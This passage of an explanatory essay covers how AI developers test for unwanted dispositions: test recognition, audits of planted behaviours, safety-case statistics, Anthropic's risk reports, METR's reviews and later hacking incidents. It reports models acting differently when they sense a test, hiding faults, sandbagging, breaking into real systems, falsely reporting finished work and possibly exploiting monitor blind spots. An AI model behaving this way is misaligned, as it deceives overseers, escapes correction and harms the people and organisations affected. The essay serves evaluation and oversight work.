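The main early evidence that recognition matters came from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user, in situations unlike those in training. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

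But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The researchers found that recognizing a test made the models take fewer covert actions and that not recognizing one made them take more, so they couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. In the extreme case, a model that recognized 97 percent of the tests and avoided covert actions only in those would show the same drop from 13 to 0.4 percent.

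Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

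*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that fits this finding. peralice gave two Claude models a task with a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line therefore revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 percent to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

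The agent's developer could do the same with the false-report test by running each job with and without a statement of what the test measures. A large difference would show that the test results can't be assumed to hold in real use. No difference would be less informative, since the agent may have recognized the test in both versions.

Developers don't always report such a comparison. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an analysis of internal activity in which Anthropic linked recognition of the test to a specific choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. The objection is fair, because the 43 percent could consist mostly of harmless choices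 or of the ones that matter.

In January 2026, Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results provided little evidence either way. This account comes from Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

### Planting a disposition to test the auditors

A developer that can't list every trigger can still measure how often its auditors find one. The equivalence test could be checked, as suggested earlier, by training a copy of the agent to misreport, and the same approach works here. The developer plants a different disposition in each of several copies, mixes them with unaltered copies, and gives them all to auditors who don't know which are which. The share of planted dispositions that the auditors find is the audit's sensitivity. The unaltered copies show how often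 the auditors raise a false alarm.

Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025 with one model, which it had trained to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this without knowing what to look for. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25 to 99 percent, and all four teams examined the same disposition. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

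AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behavior.

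| Audit | Planted behaviors found |
|---|---|
| All models, conversation only | 35.5% |
| All models, with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average over tools | 22.2% |

The easiest models to investigate had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and the hardest had learned it from conversations demonstrating it. On the hardest group, no extra tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. Success also varied between behaviors. With conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it rarely found a tendency to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. That behavior has a narrow trigger, as do false reports on overdue jobs. A tool that had the model write users' messages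 as well as its own revealed the trigger, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one group of models.

These success rates overstate the agent's usefulness in one way, because an auditor of a real model would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right. All 56 models also had a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any. But a more capable auditor with more time would probably find more.

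### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent has a certain disposition. An audit that detects 60 percent of planted cases then finds nothing. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would have the disposition, and the audit would miss 40 of them. If it never raises a false alarm, it would also clear the 900 agents without the disposition. The chance that a cleared agent has the disposition is therefore 40/940, or about 4 percent.

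The result depends on the starting estimate as much as on the audit.

| Planted cases found | Starting chance of 1% | Starting chance of 10% | Starting chance of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.8% | 8% | 44% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 4% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

False alarms make both a clean audit and an accusation weaker evidence. If auditors wrongly accuse 20 percent of agents that lack the disposition, a clean audit lowers the chance that an agent has it from 10 percent to about 5 percent, rather than to the 4 percent expected without false alarms. An accusation raises the chance only to 25 percent.

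The developer also has to measure the auditors' sensitivity with enough planted dispositions. If the auditors find 12 of 20, the 95 percent lower bound on their sensitivity is about 39 percent. At that sensitivity, a clean audit lowers the chance that the model has the disposition from 10 percent to about 6 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent requires a sensitivity of about 91 percent, and to demonstrate that, the auditors would have to find all of 32 planted dispositions.

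Repeating the audit helps only if the second audit can find what the first one missed. If two independent audits, each with 60 percent sensitivity, both found nothing, the chance that the model has the disposition would be about 2 percent. If both used the same scenarios and tools, the second might miss all the same cases, and the chance would stay near the 4 percent left after the first audit.

### Planted and natural dispositions

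These calculations assume that auditors find natural dispositions as often as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues doubt this, because narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and recognizable part of a model's internal activity. A disposition that develops gradually over long and varied training may leave less obvious traces.

Some planted dispositions may be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, while a natural bad habit may come with no tendency to hide it. The guessing at login screens was easy to see once Anthropic knew where to look. Success rates varied widely within AuditBench, and the planting method alone had a big effect. This suggests that no single sensitivity figure will apply to natural dispositions in general. A developer should plant dispositions in several ways and use the lowest success rate in the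 calculation.

A developer could check its audits directly against natural failures, by listing every misbehavior that came to light after its earlier models were released and counting how many the pre-release audits had found. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, applies similar reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It knew of some low-severity misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and took this as a sign that there might be more. The developer's list would leave out whatever nobody has noticed yet, so it would tend to make the audits look better than they are.

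### Training history, internal activity and earlier models

Developers also cite evidence that doesn't come from the model's answers. As with an audit, its value depends on how likely it would be to show no sign of the disposition if the model had it.

Training records can reveal a disposition that behavioral tests miss, as they did with the login screens. A review of those records that finds no problem is less informative. Anthropic had checked its training tasks beforehand for rewarded misbehavior, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the loopholes. A later review found that about half of the tasks involving computer use either rewarded such behavior or left an opening for it. METR adds that an unwanted disposition could come from the text a model first learns from, or from the example answers it later imitates. In both cases, a review limited to rewarded tasks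 would find no problem.

Tools for examining or altering a model's internal activity have improved audits less than one might hope. On the easiest of the AuditBench models trained on documents, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. By the earlier calculation, that would lower the chance that a model has the disposition despite a clean audit from 6.2 to 5.6 percent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the auditing agent slightly worse on average. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have. A clean internal scan therefore deserves little weight until the same scan has found planted dispositions in the same model.

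Earlier models in a family are better evidence that a disposition is present than that it is absent. All the Claude models that Anthropic tested guessed at login screens, so the next one probably would have too without a change in training. But good behavior may not carry over, and METR thought the changes in scale and training between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were too large for the older model's behavior to offer strong assurance about the newer one. In its own tests, METR found cheating in 5 runs of Opus 4.5 and 19 runs of Opus 4.6, though it checked the two models differently. Fable 5.2 also reacted far more strongly than Fable 5.1 to the mention of a benchmark.

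A disposition that is hard to find with one method may be hard to find with others, for example because nobody has thought of its trigger, so multiplying the evidence from several methods can overstate it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has an unwanted disposition, and that an audit, a training review and an internal scan would each miss 40 percent of dispositions. If the methods miss dispositions independently of one another, three clean results would lower the chance to 0.7 percent. If they all miss the same 40 percent, the chance would be about 4 percent, the same as after the audit alone.

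## Putting the evidence into a safety case

The agent's developer may by now have thousands of clean runs, an audit and a review of the training records. To explain what this evidence shows together, the developer can write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, and the argument's assumptions. For the agent, the claim might be that customers don't need to check its programming jobs. One piece of evidence is a test in which the agent made no false reports. The argument is that the test used real customers' jobs, so its result should hold for future jobs. This assumes that the grader catches most false reports and that the agent treats a test like real work.

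A claim this broad is hard to test, so the developer divides it into at least two narrower ones. The first is that false reports are rare on jobs like those in the sample. The second is that no trigger missing from the sample makes them common. Both have to be true, and extra clean runs support only the first.

| Result | Its place in the case |
|---|---|
| Margin | Part of the claim |
| Upper bound on a failure rate | Evidence that the behavior is rare on jobs like those tested |
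| Equivalence test | Evidence that a particular trigger has little effect |
| Grader's catch rate, correlation between jobs | Support for the assumptions behind the bound |
| Share of planted dispositions that auditors find | Evidence about triggers missing from the sample |
| Significant difference between conditions | Evidence against the claim |
| Nonsignificant difference | None |

A nonsignificant difference has no place in the case, though the same data may still give a useful upper bound.

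Writing out the argument also makes gaps easier to see. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* largely agrees with Anthropic's analysis of the danger that bad behavior might spread between copies of Claude Mythos after release. But Anthropic didn't mention this danger when it assessed the overall risk, so readers can't tell whether it affected the conclusion.

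### Anthropic's reports, from "very low" to "low"

Some developers publish evidence without combining it into an overall argument. Redwood Research considers Meta's report on its Muse Spark model notably better than xAI's document on Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's on GPT-5.5, because Meta reached an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model.

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports, beginning with a pilot in October 2025. Its safety policy would require an "affirmative case" for more capable future models, showing that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals (goals its developers didn't intend) to an acceptable level. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practiced making such a case for Claude Opus 4 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe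 was "very low, but not completely negligible."

The team avoided the term "safety case" because they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it met a limit set beforehand. This resembles publishing an upper bound instead of passing an equivalence test. It is a reasonable choice for a pilot, but no result can count as a failure if there is no limit to compare it with.

Three general claims supported the pilot's conclusion: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The first two claims concern ability, and only the third concerns a disposition. Bowman and colleagues didn't find these claims sufficient, so they also examined nine specific routes to disaster, such as sabotaging safety research.

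The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating for sabotage risk, "very low but not negligible." The company gave priority to sabotage that could greatly increase the probability of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. It argued that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment (a set of tests and audits for such goals) had found none, and that the model wasn't capable of undermining that assessment.

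In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The main models were now Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that Anthropic used only internally. The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", but the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists four ways the risk could be higher than estimated: the models might be better at concealment than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognize tests more often, and some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

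### One claim that supports several others

The August report divides unknown severe misalignment into two kinds. Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only on particular ones, like a disposition with a narrow trigger. Anthropic claims that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist in its models, but for context-dependent misalignment it claims only that the expected harm is low. This difference is sensible because a test is much more likely to miss a narrow trigger.

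Anthropic gives four arguments against pervasive misalignment. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely". Experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", and so does a review of how the company trained these models. Together, the four make it "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

They might, because much of the argument relies on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and control the models. If the models have that ability, a lack of visible misbehavior in earlier models or in the alignment assessment is much weaker evidence.

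Suppose, with invented figures, that models without covert capabilities have a 1 percent chance of pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would fail to stop the harm 30 percent of the time. That gives a combined chance of 0.3 percent. For models with covert capabilities, suppose the figures are 20 and 90 percent, or 18 percent combined. If there is just a 5 percent chance that the models have covert capabilities, then

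overall chance = 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 18% = 1.2%

That is four times the figure for models without covert capabilities, and about three quarters of it comes from the possibility that the claim about covert capabilities is wrong. Anthropic could therefore reduce its uncertainty more by testing that claim than by adding another argument that depends on it.

Anthropic's argument about monitoring also combines several steps. For reversible harms from its own internal use of the models, it expects a misaligned model to make many attempts, many of them covered by monitoring, so that staff would notice at least one and respond. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, monitoring covers 80 percent of them, and the monitor catches 20 percent of those. Each attempt then has a 16 percent chance of detection, and the chance that all 20 go unnoticed is 0.84 to the power of 20, or about 3 percent. If the monitor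 catches only 5 percent, that chance rises to 44 percent. Both figures assume that detecting one attempt is independent of detecting the others, so a model that found a reliable blind spot could have a much higher chance of going unnoticed.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, and has repeatedly agreed with the rating while criticizing the argument for it.

| Anthropic's report | Main models | Rating | METR's view of the rating |
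|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, not negligible | Agreed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Agreed |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Low | Agreed, as a best guess |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects mainly to the claim about hidden reasoning. Even if Opus 4 cannot conceal a complicated plan, it could act on a misaligned goal almost by instinct, without mentioning the goal in its reasoning, though METR considered this unlikely. METR also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

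In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is fair evidence for a reviewer, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

METR (2026) was more critical of the February report's section on the danger that AI might rapidly automate research. Anthropic rated that risk very low too, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that rating.

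The most important review for claims that a disposition is absent is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

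The review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions.

This agreement is about risk and gives little support to a claim that the models lack a bad disposition. Someone who can't pick locks is unlikely to commit a burglary that requires it, whatever their intentions. An argument from limited ability also has to be made again for each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive nonpublic data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early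 warning threshold for automated research. If models' research skill is growing quickly, their skill at concealment is probably growing at least somewhat, though the two skills are different.

### Incidents that came to light later

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. When the company searched those in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

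When METR took reassurance in March from weeks of public use without a major incident, nobody knew that one had happened in January. METR's statement was still correct, because the January incident happened in a test rather than in public use. But the strength of an incident-free record as evidence depends on how thoroughly people looked for incidents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Because there were only four known incidents to find, the 95 percent lower bound on the share of incidents the search would catch is only 47 percent. The people who designed the search also knew beforehand what those four incidents looked like.

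The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 36 percent). The model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's general releases, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But a claim about a disposition concerns what the model tends to do when nothing stops it, and the rate is strong evidence of that.

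Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. According to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress that some incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then backed away from this claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a security failure and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The later explanation is better because a configuration error can explain why a model was able to reach real systems, but not why it attacked them.

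### A complete case for the repaired agent

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the claims companies now make are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions, than try to verify a structured safety case.

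She is right about broad claims, since it is hard to say what observation would refute "somewhat unlikely". But a narrow claim about false reports can be precise enough to test. All figures in the following case are invented.

After the agent made 12 false reports in unchecked runs and 4 in checked ones, its developer retrained it. The developer now wants to tell customers that they can leave its programming jobs unchecked for the next six months. It divides this into two claims:

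- On jobs like those that customers sent between March and May, the agent makes a false report in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, whether its instructions promise a check or rule one out.
- No trigger missing from those jobs is likely to push the rate above that limit during the six months.

A false report that nobody catches costs a customer $1,100, and the developer will accept an average loss of 11 cents per job, so the limit is 1 in 10,000 jobs. If both rates are below that limit, the difference between them must be too, so the first claim also covers the trigger that caused the original problem.

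By the rule of three, about 30,000 clean independent runs in each condition would support the first claim, but the test needs several corrections.

| Correction | Invented finding | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30,000 |
| Two bounds share the 5 percent chance of error | 2.5 percent each | 37,000 |
| Grader misses some false reports | It catches 285 of 300 planted ones | 40,000 |
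| Jobs from the same customer are alike | Four jobs per customer, correlation of 0.1 | 52,000 |
| Agent recognizes some runs as tests | 5 percent of runs | 55,000 |

The developer needs one bound for the agent's false-report rate and another for the grader's catch rate, so it allows each a 2.5 percent chance of error. That replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 3.69. At that stricter level, 285 out of 300 means that the grader catches at least 92 percent of false reports. The design effect for the jobs is 1 + 3 × 0.1, or 1.3. Altogether,

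*n* = 3.69 × 1.3 / (0.0001 × 0.92 × 0.95) ≈ 55,000

At 10 cents a run, the 110,000 runs cost $11,000. Before the first run, the developer publishes the labeling rule, the source of the jobs, the limit and the number of runs. It stops changing the agent and uses only jobs that played no part in the retraining. The grader can't see whether the agent was told to expect a check, and people review every run the grader flags. The 300 planted reports go through the same review, so the catch rate reflects the reviewers' mistakes as well as the grader's. The test finds no false reports in either condition, which supports the first claim.

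This plan would often fail good agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would pass only about 37 percent of the time. Allowing up to two confirmed false reports in each condition would raise that to about 86 percent, but the test would then need about 107,000 runs per condition.

Next, the developer checks that the test can fail a model that has the disposition. The developer trains a copy of the agent to misreport in 1 of every 1,000 unchecked runs and puts it through the whole procedure. In 55,000 runs, the grader should catch about 50 false reports from the copy, so if the copy passes, something in the procedure is broken.

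For the second claim, the developer makes 20 more copies that each misreport in response to a different trigger, and hides them among unaltered copies. Auditors find 17 of the 20, raise no false alarms, and find nothing in the repaired agent. The 95 percent lower bound on their detection rate is about 66 percent, so someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of a hidden trigger should lower that to about 4 percent.

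That makes the second claim the weak part of the case. The developer shouldn't summarize the whole case as "95 percent confidence", because that figure applies only to the first claim. Doubling the number of runs would barely affect the 4 percent. Planting more dispositions or using auditors with better methods might affect it more, but some triggers will only turn up in real use.

After release, the developer therefore takes a daily random sample of 2,000 real unchecked jobs and compares the agent's reports with the logs. Four confirmed false reports in a month's sample of 60,000 jobs is a good threshold for withdrawing the claim. If the true rate is at the limit of 1 in 10,000, a month's sample will contain at least four about 82 percent of the time, compared with only about 0.3 percent at a tenth of that rate.

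METR asked Anthropic in 2025 which evidence was critical to its conclusion. The agent's developer can answer that question in advance by listing the findings that would make it withdraw the case:

- A month's sample contains four or more confirmed false reports.
- Anyone finds a condition that occurs in customers' jobs and pushes the rate above 1 in 10,000.
- The grader catches less than 92 percent of a new batch of planted reports.
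- The agent turns out to recognize many more than 5 percent of the test runs.
- Some of the test jobs turn out to have been in the retraining data.

The case also expires if the developer retrains the agent, gives it new tools, or sells it to customers with different kinds of jobs. The 110,000 runs then no longer test the product in use, though none of these changes shows that the agent has become dishonest.

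### What a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can often spot a weak claim of absence by its wording. These invented examples all concern the original, unrepaired agent or one like it.

| What the developer writes | Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no significant difference between checked and unchecked runs (p = 0.07)." | A nonsignificant result offered as absence | There is no upper bound. With 4 and 11 false reports in 1,000 runs each, the data allow about 13 extra per 1,000. |
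| "Unchecked runs are honest 99 percent as often as checked ones." | A ratio of success rates | Failures are rare, so the ratio is bound to be near 1. The ratio of failure rates is 0.33. |
| "The difference is within our margin of 15 per 1,000." | A margin chosen late | No dated plan mentions the margin, and it is just above the measured upper bound of 14.5. |
| "The agent reports falsely in only 3 of 1,000 jobs." | A pooled average | There is no breakdown by type of job. The rate for moving databases could be 1 in 5. |
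| "The agent reports falsely in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs." | A bound quoted beyond its population | The developer doesn't say where the test jobs came from, or customers use the agent for other work. |

A reviewer can check the first two with a calculator if the developer has published the raw counts. To check for the late margin, the reviewer needs a plan with a reliable date, such as one filed with an outside body. For the pooled average and the misplaced bound, the reviewer needs a list of job types with the runs and failures for each, and a similar list for real use.

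Other faults, such as adjusting the agent until it passes or quietly dropping runs with unreadable logs, may leave no trace in the published text. Finding them requires the complete record of test runs, including abandoned ones. A reviewer who has only the developer's report, as METR's had in October, can judge whether the argument is coherent but has to trust the developer's counts.
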